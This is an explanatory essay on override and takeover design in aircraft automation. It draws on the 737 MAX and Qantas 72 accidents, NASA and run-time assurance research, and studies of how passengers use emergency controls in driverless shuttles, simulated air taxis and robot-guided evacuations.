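A takeover protects the people on board when the pilot is wrong or unconscious, while an override lets the pilot step in when the machine is wrong. A designer may want both, but only one of pilot and machine can have final control when their commands conflict, and either can be wrong.

In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, part of work for NASA on flying with smaller crews, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) argue that designers have to settle in advance who has ultimate authority in each situation. Otherwise somebody must decide during the flight what the situation is, and whoever decides that has the real authority. They conclude that a system that protects the aircraft from a malicious crew, or from an incapacitated crew that it cannot tell from a malicious one, can never let the crew override it when it fails.

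The conclusion is too strong if the machine can distinguish healthy pilots from incapacitated ones. A healthy pilot can press two buttons in the right order, but a pilot having a seizure almost certainly can't. An override that requires several deliberate actions, which Alves and colleagues themselves recommend as a "lockout", can therefore help against both a faulty machine and some incapacitated pilots. It doesn't help when the pilot is conscious and able to press the buttons but mistaken, so the designer still has to decide whether the pilot or the machine has the final say in that case.

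Whether pilots should be able to override the system depends on how often each is wrong. Suppose the system takes over 1,000 times, and a faulty sensor causes 20 of those takeovers, each of which will end in a crash unless the pilot overrides it. If pilots override 16 of the 20 in time, they save 16 aircraft. The other 980 takeovers are necessary. If pilots wrongly override 1 percent of them and crash, about 10 aircraft are lost, and the override is still worth having. At 3 percent, about 29 are lost, and the override does more harm than good. An override that helps a trained crew could therefore endanger a beginner.

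The pilot's ability to override false takeovers may not justify accepting more of them. Alves and colleagues warn against the same reasoning for alarms. If designers tolerate false alarms because the pilot can dismiss them, pilots may start to ignore real ones. In their example, a monitor may raise about one false alarm per aircraft per year and miss no more than one danger in ten, a combination they call demanding.

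### Six kinds of override

| Design | Error it guards against | Error it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch, used before flight | A system that the pilot knows to be faulty or unsuitable for the trip | The system misses every danger on that flight, and the switch is no help with a fault that first appears in the air |
| Button or paddle held during a takeover | A false takeover, for as long as the pilot holds it | A disoriented pilot holds it through a recovery that was necessary |
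| Greater force on the stick | A false takeover, without the pilot having to find a switch | A panicking pilot pushes hard enough to win, or a pilot who is right does not |
| Override only after the manoeuvre | A startled pilot interrupts a recovery halfway | A false manoeuvre runs to its end |
| Override for some hazards only | The pilot's errors on some hazards and the machine's on the rest | The machine mistakes one hazard for another and applies the wrong rule |
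| No override | Any mistake or malice by someone on board | Any machine error that the machine itself cannot detect |

F-16 pilots can switch off Auto GCAS, which helps when they plan to fly in a way that would trigger it. But they may forget to switch it back on. A button that overrides the system only while held down prevents this, because the protection returns when the pilot lets go. But holding the button occupies a hand, possibly for a long time if a fault in the system persists.

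Using force on the controls to trigger an override is attractive because pilots pull on the stick anyway. US rules for airliners require that a pilot can initially counteract a failed automatic system without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching it off or by moving the flight controls in the normal way. But force is not a reliable sign of a pilot's judgement. The Lufthansa co-pilot who had a seizure, for example, pushed hard on a rudder pedal without meaning to. A low force threshold also makes accidental override easier. Alves and colleagues report that at least two airliners were lost after somebody bumped the control yoke and disengaged the autopilot.

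Making the pilot wait until the manoeuvre ends before taking back control is reasonable for a pull-up that lasts a few seconds, provided the manoeuvre cannot itself cause a crash, but it would be unreasonable for a 15-minute automatic landing.

If the pilot can override takeovers for only some hazards, the designer can give the final decision on each hazard to whichever of the pilot or computer has better information about it. An air taxi's computer measures the aircraft's speed and tilt well, so it could block a command that would make the aircraft lose control. The pilot can look out of the window, so the pilot could override a takeover for an obstacle. The weakness, which Alves and colleagues identified, is that whichever part classifies the hazard effectively decides whether the pilot can override. If a faulty sensor makes the computer wrongly detect an imminent stall, the pilot may be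 unable to override the takeover.

### The 737 MAX and an override that crews had to find

The Boeing 737 MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The Indonesian investigators' final report, summarised in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), criticised the design for relying on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

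Pilots had two ways to intervene. They could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. They could also disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cut-out switches between the seats, but then they had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on the preliminary accident reports, describes how these overrides worked on three flights. On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew took off in an aircraft whose left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. After the nose moved down several times, the captain used the cut-out switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and flew to Jakarta with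 manual trim. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had helped the crew by noticing that the aircraft was diving.

The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds, the crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS acted again. It paused while the flaps were out, then acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every movement, but the last few only partly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

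On 10 March 2019 the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The crew discussed the cut-out switches after the second nose-down movement, and the flight data are consistent with their using them. But the captain had reversed only part of the first movement, so the aircraft was still out of trim and the crew had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. About 32 seconds before impact the flight recorder showed two short electric trim movements, which suggests that the switches were on again. Five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

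The override on the Ethiopian flight stopped the automatic system but left the aircraft out of trim. Pilots who switch off a faulty system must still be able to fly the aircraft, so an override should also restore the last safe setting, or at least give them an easy way to restore it.

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as a faulty MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause this. The test pilots never experienced the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that came with such a failure. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and act immediately, and rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic". According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would react within three seconds,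 but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

Boeing also expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, a failure they had a checklist for. MCAS paused after each correction, which may have made it look like something else. Before the Lion Air crash, neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned MCAS. According to the NTSB, the FAA ordered a change to the manual in November 2018, four months before the Ethiopian crash. The change added a description of the repeated nose-down movements and an instruction to switch off the electric motor and leave it off for the rest of the flight.

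### Qantas Flight 72 and an override that came too late

Relying on one sensor was an obvious weakness of the 737 MAX, but adding sensors does not by itself stop a computer from acting on false data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with three sensor units, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one unit began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected and the captain flew by hand. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the nose down.

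*In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport safety investigators (the ATSB), traces this to how the computers compared the three units. When all three agreed on the angle of attack, the computers averaged the first two. When the first or second differed sharply from the others, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This usually worked very well, but if several false spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, one could arrive as the remembered value expired and be taken for a genuine reading.

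The captain pulled back on the stick at once. According to the ATSB, the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and descended about 150 feet in that time. It lost 690 feet in all before the captain could return to the original altitude. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less steeply, and again did not respond to the stick for at least two seconds. Nobody died, but at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many of them because they were not wearing seat belts.

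The crew could not have found the right override from the aircraft's warnings and messages. They received stall and overspeed warnings in level flight, and fault messages that scrolled faster than they could deal with. They concluded that the display was not helping and telephoned the airline's maintenance staff, who suggested switching off one of the flight control computers, but the warnings continued. The faulty part was the sensor unit, which worked normally again after somebody turned it off and on.

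The A330 and its sister model, the A340, had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only known case of the design error causing a pitch-down. The ATSB found that this rate was within the limit the certification rules accept for a hazard that severe. A design can therefore meet the rules and still contain a fault that pilots cannot override in time. Airbus redesigned the software afterwards.

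### What the accidents mean for an override

A computer comparing two sensors can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong. Detecting the disagreement is enough if the aircraft can fly safely without the automatic function, because the function can switch itself off. Boeing's redesigned MCAS does this when its two sensors disagree. A fully automated aircraft cannot switch off the function that flies it, so it needs at least three independent sources or a model of its own motion to identify which reading is wrong. Qantas Flight 72 shows that engineers have to test the comparison against repeated errors as well as a single steady one.

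If the machine can repeat a command, the limit has to apply to the total as well as to each command. Suppose a system lowers the nose by two units each time and the pilot takes back one and a half. After ten rounds the aircraft is five units out of trim, although no single command was large. After the accidents, Dan Elwell of the FAA said the revised MCAS could operate only once unless the problem had been "completely resolved", Air101 (2019) reported. A limit on duration can also be too loose. The first nose-down command on Qantas 72 lasted less than two seconds and threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling.

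The NTSB recommended that aircraft direct pilots to the most important action when several warnings come at once. It compared both 737 MAX accidents with Air France 447, whose crew could not connect the messages on their screens with the right procedure. A small aircraft could do this better than an airliner because it has fewer systems. After a takeover, the display needs to show whether the pilot or the machine is flying, what the machine is avoiding and which control ends the takeover. It should leave out secondary warnings caused by the same fault.

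An override can prevent an accident only if it takes effect in time. If a pilot needs three seconds to recognise a false command and the aircraft takes two more to respond, an air taxi sinking at 5 metres per second falls 25 metres before the override takes effect. Below that height the override comes too late, and the designer should not count it as protection. Only better sensor checks or a tighter limit on the machine's commands can help there. A remote supervisor could prevent even fewer of these accidents, because the link adds further delay.

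### Three layers and a safety pilot

An aircraft can also have several systems that override one another. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network would fly a modified F-16 or Learjet into formation with another aircraft, whose pilot would fly a planned route, and three layers could intervene.

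| Layer | What it watches for | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time assurance | A collision with the other aircraft, or leaving the permitted area | Changes the network's command as little as possible |
| Envelope monitor | The aircraft's own limits, such as roll, airspeed and load | Disconnects the experiment and gives control to the safety pilot |
| Safety pilot | Everything, including dangers that the software does not cover | Takes control at any time |

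A selector sends the aircraft either the filtered command or the safety pilot's, without mixing them. The pilot's stick is always connected to the selector, so the pilot's command is ready when the selector switches to it.

Each layer could work as designed and still cause an accident together with the others. A search for broken components would miss such conflicts. To find them, Hobbs and colleagues examined every signal that one part sends to another. They asked whether it would be dangerous to send the signal in the wrong situation, not send it, send it too early or late, or keep sending it for too long or stop too soon. For each danger, they looked for possible causes and wrote a requirement to prevent it.

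The two automatic layers can conflict. If the envelope monitor disconnects the experiment at 60 degrees of bank, but the run-time assurance needs 70 degrees to avoid the other aircraft, a startled pilot would have to take over in the middle of an avoidance turn. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the run-time assurance to keep its manoeuvres inside the monitor's limits and to be able to prevent a collision from any state those limits allow.

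The second conflict is that the safety pilot's request for control goes through the envelope monitor, so a fault in the monitor could block it. Hobbs and colleagues say a faulty monitor must switch to the pilot by default and alert the pilot to the failure. The selector must do the same if it receives no signal from the run-time assurance. They also expect the pilot's connection to the selector to need two to four separate paths.

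A wrong status display can leave nobody flying the aircraft. If the monitor has given control to the pilot but the screen still shows the network in charge, the pilot has no reason to act. In the opposite error, the screen shows the pilot in charge while the network is still flying, which leads the pilot to make inputs that conflict with the network's.

A pilot who does not know the automatic limits may also intervene before the software would have acted. In a flight test this wastes the test, and in normal service it would replace a good recovery with a hurried one. The remedy was to review both sets of limits in the briefing before every test. Pilots also have to know what the software does not handle. For example, the run-time assurance does not account for the turbulent wake of the aircraft ahead, so it might steer into the wake to avoid a collision.

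Hobbs and colleagues give the pilot control in nearly every conflict with the machine. That is sensible for a daytime test in clear weather with a professional who is watching for trouble, but it works much less well if the pilot is impaired. They list impairment as a danger, but only require pilots to assess their own health beforehand and end the test early if they suspect a problem. In an air taxi, a fault that gives control to an unconscious pilot would leave no one flying the aircraft. The default there should be an independent automatic landing that a fit pilot can cancel.

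### Handing control back

After a successful takeover, the machine can automatically return control at once or keep it until some condition is met. Hobbs and colleagues call the second option "latched". Returning control at once suits small corrections because the pilot is still steering afterwards. After a large manoeuvre, the pilot may have let go of the stick, and an automatic return can create what Alves and colleagues call an "authority gap", in which whoever is supposed to be flying does not act.

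The machine should offer control and continue flying until the pilot accepts it. Human crews already do this aloud, with one pilot giving up control and the other confirming that they have it. The pilot may also ask for control before the machine offers it. Alves and colleagues describe a pilot who returns to the cockpit after a break and sees the aircraft climbing when it should be on approach. The pilot asks for control to descend again, not knowing that air traffic control has ordered the climb. Their system would need to recognize that the pilot had missed the call, explain the order, and agree on the next step with the pilot before handing over control.

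Making the pilot wait for a briefing before taking control is safe only if the machine has assessed the situation correctly. If a false sensor reading is making the aircraft climb, the pilot cannot stop the climb until the briefing is over. Pilots can reasonably wait for a briefing when they take over after a normal automatic phase, but an emergency override should not require one.

Besides describing the hazard, the briefing has to tell the pilot the speed, the height, whether the aircraft is in trim and which protections have stopped working. After the second pitch-down on Qantas 72, the captain discovered for himself that the automatic trim had failed. The aircraft had a message telling him to trim by hand, but displayed it only in a different control mode. In a light aircraft or air taxi, three short lines on the main screen would probably be enough: what happened, what the aircraft is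 doing now and what the pilot must do.

If the machine took over because the pilot seemed incapacitated, Alves and colleagues want it to confirm that the pilot is competent before returning control, but they do not say how. It could ask the pilot to hold a heading and height for a short time while it stays ready to take over again. This tests more than a button press does. A pilot short of oxygen might still pass and then get worse, so the machine should keep monitoring the pilot for a while after returning control.

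A harder case is a pilot who gets control back and immediately repeats the command that caused the takeover. The machine could keep control for longer each time and finally land, but counting takeovers cannot show which side is at fault. In the Lion Air recording, the pilots and the machine corrected each other more than 20 times, and the machine was the one repeating the mistake. Before locking the pilot out, the machine should therefore check the hazard with a sensor that played no part in the first takeover. If that sensor confirms the danger, the machine has good grounds to keep control; otherwise it should warn the pilot and stop intervening for that hazard.

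Full automation avoids most of this, because nobody on board takes back control. The problem returns if a remote supervisor can steer. The supervisor needs the same briefing as a pilot on board but can see and hear less of what is happening.

### Who answers for the flight

Under US law, the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for an aircraft's operation and is the "final authority" on it, according to the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3). In an emergency, the pilot may depart from other rules as far as the emergency requires. But if an automatic system took control of an aircraft with no override, the pilot would be unable to exercise this legal authority.

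The King Air crew who left Autoland on could have cancelled it with one press. The Air Current argued that they would almost certainly have taken the blame if the landing had gone wrong, whether or not they had enough information to supervise the system. Their company accepted that they had this supervisory role when it said they were ready to take control if the system malfunctioned.

The argument for holding the pilot accountable is that someone must be accountable and a machine cannot be. Anna Dietrich, an autonomy consultant, separates responsibility for a task, which can be given to a machine, from accountability, which only a person or an organisation can have. Her distinction does not settle which person or organisation should be accountable. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for every phase of flight, asks what information and capability people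 must have before they can be held accountable for an aircraft.

His question is a better guide to responsibility than the title of pilot in command. A pilot who knows what the machine is doing, has a working override and has time to use it should be responsible for leaving the machine on. The 737 MAX pilots had a working override, but nobody had told the Lion Air crews about the system they needed to stop. The Ethiopian crew flew after the FAA had changed the manual, but they too had to identify the problem among several misleading warnings. In its recommendations, the NTSB addressed the manufacturer's assumptions and did not analyse the pilots' actions. It noted that experts generally expect designers to limit the consequences of any human error. If a takeover locks the pilot out for its last five seconds, the manufacturer should be responsible for what the aircraft does in those seconds,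 and the pilot for any careless flying that led to the takeover.

Opinion among pilots may also change with experience. After Cirrus introduced a parachute for the whole aircraft in 1998, some pilots who used it faced criticism because they might have been able to land by hand. The company now credits the parachute with saving 270 lives, and using it has become normal. Pilots may likewise come to expect more justification for overriding a takeover system than for leaving it on.

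Taking the pilot out of the aircraft does not have to change the law. Reliable Robotics expects to keep a trained pilot in command on the ground who remains accountable for the flight. This is straightforward when each pilot has one aircraft. But a pilot supervising three may be dealing with one when another makes a mistake, and it would be hard to call that pilot the final authority over a flight nobody was watching. The company that decided how many aircraft each pilot supervises should then share the blame.

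Investigators can apply these distinctions only if they know whether the pilot or the machine was flying at each moment. Hobbs and colleagues require their test aircraft to record the inputs and commands of both the neural network and the run-time assurance, and when the assurance was active. An aircraft in service should also record each override, each offer of control and what the pilot's screen showed at the time.

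## Planning for passengers who never use the override

Unlike pilots, passengers aren't trained to override the machine and aren't responsible for the safety of the flight. Some designers give passengers no controls, while others add a button or a simple joystick so that someone on board can step in if the machine malfunctions. Such a control makes flights safer only if passengers use it when they need it and leave it alone otherwise.

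Most passengers will never touch the override, which is harmless on nearly every flight because nothing needs correcting. Their inaction does harm if the company's *safety case*, the documented argument that the aircraft is safe enough to carry people, relies on passengers to act. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the machine fails in a way a passenger could correct ten times in a million flights. If the safety case assumes that passengers will correct nine of those ten failures, the regulator will expect one accident per million flights from these failures. If passengers correct only one in 20, there will be 9.5. This error is easy to make because years of uneventful flights would not reveal it.

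### Six reasons for doing nothing

For the UK Department for Transport's *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services* (2025), researchers put 91 people, ten of them children, into virtual emergencies in a self-driving taxi. Each person went through three of six scenes, which included a flood, a collision and a fire with doors that would not open. The researchers worked out that, without a driver, a passenger has to notice the problem, judge how serious it is, choose a response, operate the control and tell somebody. A passenger in an air taxi would have to do the same, and could fail to act for several reasons.

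- **They see no danger.** A battery can overheat while the cabin stays quiet.
- **They trust the machine too much.** They notice an odd turn and assume that the aircraft has a reason for it.
- **They fear making things worse.** Pressing an unfamiliar button high above a city may seem riskier than sitting still.
- **They don't know how.** They cannot find the control, or do not know what it will do.
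- **They wait for someone else.** Another passenger or the supervisor on the ground must surely have noticed.
- **They have too little time.** The aircraft hits something before they have finished deciding.

The fear of making things worse is sometimes good judgement. A passenger who leaves a joystick alone because they cannot fly is probably right, even if the machine is flying badly. The other reasons need different remedies. A briefing helps someone who doesn't know how to use the control, but not someone who has only two seconds to act. All six reasons look the same in the company's records, because in each case nobody pressed the button. To tell them apart, the company would need cabin recordings or interviews.

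The Department for Transport's researchers found that disabled, older and younger passengers were the most likely to have trouble. They also think fear of prejudice or of being misjudged could stop some people from asking for help. The study was about road taxis and produced no rates of use. Its scenes lasted 10 to 15 seconds and a moderator encouraged people to talk through what they would do, so it is better evidence of what passengers need than of how many would act.

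### What passengers do in simulated air taxis

Studies of simulated flight have mostly measured comfort and trust. In *Experiencing Urban Air Mobility*, Papenfuss, Stolz and colleagues (2023) sat 30 people in a full-size mock-up of a four-seat air taxi at the German Aerospace Center. Through a headset, they saw the real cabin and a virtual Hamburg outside the windows. The simulated flight from the city centre to the airport took ten minutes. A tablet showed passengers the route and let them call a control centre, but it did not let them steer or land the aircraft.

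Each person made one ordinary flight with a flight attendant and one without. Wellbeing ratings after the flight averaged above four out of five on almost every question, and the attendant made no significant difference. On a further flight, the control centre called to say that the landing site had closed, and the passenger only had to confirm that they understood. Papenfuss and colleagues concluded that passengers want to know what the aircraft intends to do, and that an attendant is unnecessary but can help when plans change.

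Other experiments tested what the cabin displays should show. *Human-Computer Interaction and Human-AI Collaboration in Advanced Air Mobility* (2024), a review, describes a simulator study in which Kim and Ji gave 34 people different displays. Information about the aircraft's movements and the hazards it had detected significantly raised their trust. More trust helps sell tickets, but it could make an override less useful, because passengers who see that the aircraft has detected some hazards may assume it has detected them all.

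Simulators can also make passengers seem more trusting than they would be in the air. In *Fly Away* (2025), 40 people took virtual air-taxi flights, some in a chair that moved with the aircraft and some in one that stayed still. The motion, which the German simulator lacked, lowered their trust, understanding and acceptance.

Surveys are an even less direct measure of behaviour. According to Papenfuss and colleagues, 53 percent of respondents in a 2021 market study in Hamburg thought they were unlikely to try an air taxi, while in another study 90 percent of people found air taxis generally useful after a virtual flight. Neither figure predicts whether a passenger on board would press a button.

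Anyone in the front seats of a Cirrus light aeroplane can pull a handle to deploy a whole-aircraft parachute, and accident records show how often people have done so. Air & Space's *Those Parachutes for Small Airplanes Really Do Save Lives* describes a study of 288 Cirrus accidents from 2001 to 2016. Somebody deployed the parachute in 57 of them, about one in five, and the odds of a death were 13 times lower in those accidents. The parachute may have been no use in some of the other 231. For example, Cirrus recommends landing straight ahead instead of using it below 500 feet.

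Dean Olson, who led the study, suspects that some people resist using the parachute because pulling the handle turns a pilot into a passenger. Someone who is already a passenger has no control to give up, so they shouldn't feel that reluctance. But most of the people who had to decide in these accidents were presumably pilots, who knew when an aircraft was beyond saving. A passenger would find that much harder to judge.

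### Stop buttons in driverless shuttles

Ground vehicles are only an analogy for aircraft, but some have carried members of the public with a working stop button. For *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2020) took 119 people on 62 rides around a Berlin office campus in a small driverless bus that averaged 10 kilometres per hour. The rules required a safety steward on board, so the researchers introduced the steward as a note-taker, which left riders with the impression that nobody was supervising the vehicle.

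Somebody pressed the emergency button on 28 of the 62 rides (45 percent), although no emergency had occurred. The riders told the interviewer that they wanted to test how the shuttle would react. One was curious because they did not know what would happen.

This result does not mean that 45 percent of air-taxi flights would end in an unneeded landing, because the researchers had told riders they could press the button and had recruited them from earlier mobility projects and a group for people who wanted to ride in an automated vehicle. The shuttle was also moving at little more than jogging pace. EasyMile, which makes the same shuttle, reports in *The road is there to share with driverless shuttles* that neither passengers nor the remote supervisor made a manual stop during a ten-month trial on a 600-metre route. The company takes this as a sign that the technology was working. Not using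 the override was harmless if no stop was needed, but the record would be the same if passengers had missed a danger that happened to pass.

The two trials suggest that passengers' curiosity about the button depends heavily on what they have heard about it and how safe it seems to press. An air-taxi company therefore faces a trade-off in its briefing. Some passengers will try the control if it is described as something to try, but calling it a last resort will make some hesitate when they need it.

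Even on the ground, an unneeded stop can hurt someone. *EasyMile suspends tests following passenger injury* (Muir, 2020) reports that a shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, stopped suddenly from 7.1 miles per hour, and a passenger slid from her seat to the floor and needed medical attention. A curious passenger in Berlin briefly delayed a bus, but an air taxi cannot simply stop, so a curious passenger could send it to an unfamiliar landing site.

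Robotaxi developers have tried to plan for both non-use and misuse. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behavior* (2019) recommends that passengers always have a stop button within reach. When someone presses it, the car should look for a place to stop out of traffic, and stop in its lane only if there is none. The car should also respond at once, by slowing down or with a spoken message, so the passenger knows the request has worked. To discourage misuse, the consortium suggests warning labels, careful placement or a control that needs two separate motions. The guidance contains no figures on how often passengers press such buttons, and it leaves open whether they should be able to cancel a stop.

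In an aircraft, requiring two motions to activate the button is a sensible guard against a stray elbow or a playing child, provided that a passenger with weak hands or poor eyesight can manage them. It should be possible to cancel until the aircraft is committed to a landing, so that pressing the button by mistake causes a small detour at most.

Panic is harder to design for, because the passenger believes there is an emergency. In the German simulator study's questionnaire on fear of flying, shaking in the wind and strong vibration in turbulence scored highest. Both are usually harmless, so a bumpy ride may be the most likely trigger for an unneeded override.

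Passengers may also want to use the override for reasons unrelated to the machine. *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022) lists claustrophobia, a threatening fellow passenger and a fire in the cabin as reasons to leave a driverless car. It also discusses whether an eight-year-old travelling alone, or a drunk adult, should be allowed to override the vehicle. Disabling the override for a drunk passenger would prevent some misuse, but that passenger may be the only person who can smell smoke.

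### Following a robot through smoke

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known experiment on excessive trust in a machine. Paul Robinette and colleagues asked 42 volunteers, most of them students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room first and drove in circles. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter announced that it had broken down.

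While the volunteers sat in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through. Robinette said that all of them followed it, however badly it had performed before. But he told R&D World that three of the 42 left by the marked exit. The accounts may refer to different parts of the experiment, since some volunteers questioned the robot when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Others still followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

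The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reported that they also considered less alarming explanations. The volunteers may have guessed that they were in no danger, been polite, or thought that following the robot was part of the task. Students may also trust technology more than other people do. *The Development of Overtrust* adds that some participants followed the robot even though they had noticed it was going the wrong way, perhaps because people shift responsibility to the machine in risky situations. This would combine two of the reasons for non-use, trusting too much and waiting for someone else to act.

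Later experiments produced more varied results. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a virtual emergency in which a robot offered to lead people to an exit, sometimes after making a mistake and sometimes while a crowd ran the other way.

| What the person had seen | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% |
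| A mistake, no crowd | 60% |
| No mistake, a crowd running the other way | 45% |
| A mistake and a crowd running the other way | Under 12% |

When several robots stood at corners and pointed the way, instead of one robot leading the person, no more than 27 percent of people followed their directions. So people do not obey every machine in an emergency, and seeing other people disagree with a machine can influence them more than its earlier mistakes.

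People seem to comply more when the smoke is real. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during experiments with 112 people, and about 95 percent followed a robot to a distant and less familiar exit. This confirms that people readily follow a robot, but it is not a replication of the 2016 finding about faulty robots, because following a robot that seems to work may be reasonable.

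None of these experiments involved flight, so the comparison is imperfect. Excessive trust may lead more people to go along with a faulty machine in an air taxi than in a smoky building. A person in a corridor can see another exit and walk to it, whereas an air-taxi passenger has only an unfamiliar override. The volunteers had to get up and walk to go along with a faulty robot, but a passenger only has to stay seated. A small cabin also has no crowd whose behaviour might make the passenger doubt the machine.

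Wagner also found that people's recorded movements often conflicted with their own accounts. Designers should therefore put little weight on passengers' answers about whether they would press the button.

### When an override costs more than it saves

A simple calculation can show whether a passenger override is likely to help. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that in a million flights the machine fails ten times in a way that a passenger could fix. Passengers notice half of these failures. They act in time on a fifth of those they notice, and handle half of those correctly. The number of flights saved is

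10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5

In the same million flights, passengers override a healthy machine 100 times, and 2 percent of those overrides end in an accident:

100 × 0.02 = 2

Over a million flights, the override would prevent an average of 0.5 accidents and cause two, so there would be 1.5 more accidents than with no override at all. For it to prevent as many accidents as it causes, unneeded overrides would have to fall from 100 to 25, or the risk of an accident from each one would have to fall from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Alternatively, passengers would have to fix one in five of the ten failures instead of one in 20.

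The next table changes some of the assumptions and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Flights saved | Flights lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Prompts: passengers notice 90% of failures | 0.9 | 2 | −1.1 |
| Practice: 40% act in time and 80% of those do it correctly | 1.6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| A better machine: one fixable failure instead of ten | 0.05 | 2 | −1.95 |
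| More curiosity: 1,000 unneeded overrides | 0.5 | 20 | −19.5 |
| A "land now" button instead of a joystick | 0.54 | 0.3 | +0.24 |

The last row assumes that the button works for only six of the ten failures, because it depends on the automatic landing system, and that 90 percent of the passengers who press it in time do so correctly. It also assumes that people press the button needlessly three times as often as they would needlessly use a joystick, because it is so easy to press, and that only one in 1,000 of those needless landings ends in an accident. The button comes out ahead despite the extra misuse, mainly because each mistake is much less dangerous.

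The case for the override weakens as the automation improves, because passengers have fewer failures to fix but are just as likely to use it out of curiosity or fear of turbulence. An override that is worth having in its first year could therefore do more harm than good a few software versions later.

One hundred unneeded overrides in a million flights is one in 10,000, which may be optimistic. The Berlin rate was thousands of times higher, although the researchers had given those riders permission. A company can't tell whether its override saves lives unless it knows its own rate of unneeded overrides.

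### Choosing between the remedies

**Practice before flight** most helps people who don't know how to act or are afraid to. In *I Pulled the Chute … In a Full Motion Simulator*, Koszuta (2023), who is not a pilot, described rehearsing for a pilot's collapse in a Cirrus and concluded, "There is no way this comes naturally." She first took a free online course of an hour and a half. In the simulator, she followed a laminated checklist that hung around her neck, pressed three autopilot buttons, entered the emergency code and asked an instructor playing the controller to guide her to an airport. Then she pulled the parachute handle.

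This is only one person's account, and she had travelled to practise and knew what was coming. Such a course suits the partner of an aircraft owner, who may fly in the same aircraft for years, but nobody will take one before a ten-minute taxi ride. An operator could instead let passengers press a dummy button in the boarding area and see what the screen would show. That takes half a minute, and might also satisfy some of the curiosity that led riders in Berlin to press the real button.

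A "land now" button, like the one that starts Autoland, requires one decision and no flying skill. Even a well-designed joystick requires much more. In *Development of Urban Air Mobility (UAM) Vehicles for Ease of Operation*, Battiste and Strybel describe a simplified joystick from NASA's Ames Research Center for people with minimal pilot training. Below five knots, pushing the stick moves the aircraft forward, and separate buttons make it climb, descend or turn. In a second mode for faster flight, the pilot points the aircraft with the stick, pushes the stick forward to speed up and pulls a trigger to set the speed. Someone who has had a few lessons could probably manage this, but a frightened passenger would first have to work out which mode the aircraft was in.

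Passengers who fear making things worse may be more willing to press a button that interrupts the flight only briefly. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that people avoid emergency stops because stopping and restarting a system is costly, and proposes a button that interrupts it only for a set time. In a multirotor, the button might make the aircraft hover for 20 seconds, open a call to the ground and then continue the trip unless somebody asked to land. Hovering would be a poor choice with smoke in the cabin or little battery left, so this button could supplement a landing button but not replace it.

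**A call to a remote supervisor** lets the passenger share the decision with someone. ANSI (2020), the US standards institute, reported guidance from an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), that strongly supports giving passengers in driverless fleets a stop function, a call function or both. The group's director, Edward Straub, compared these functions with the buttons in a lift, where people know they do not control the lift but can stop it and ask for help. A supervisor can reassure a passenger alarmed by turbulence, which should prevent many unneeded landings.

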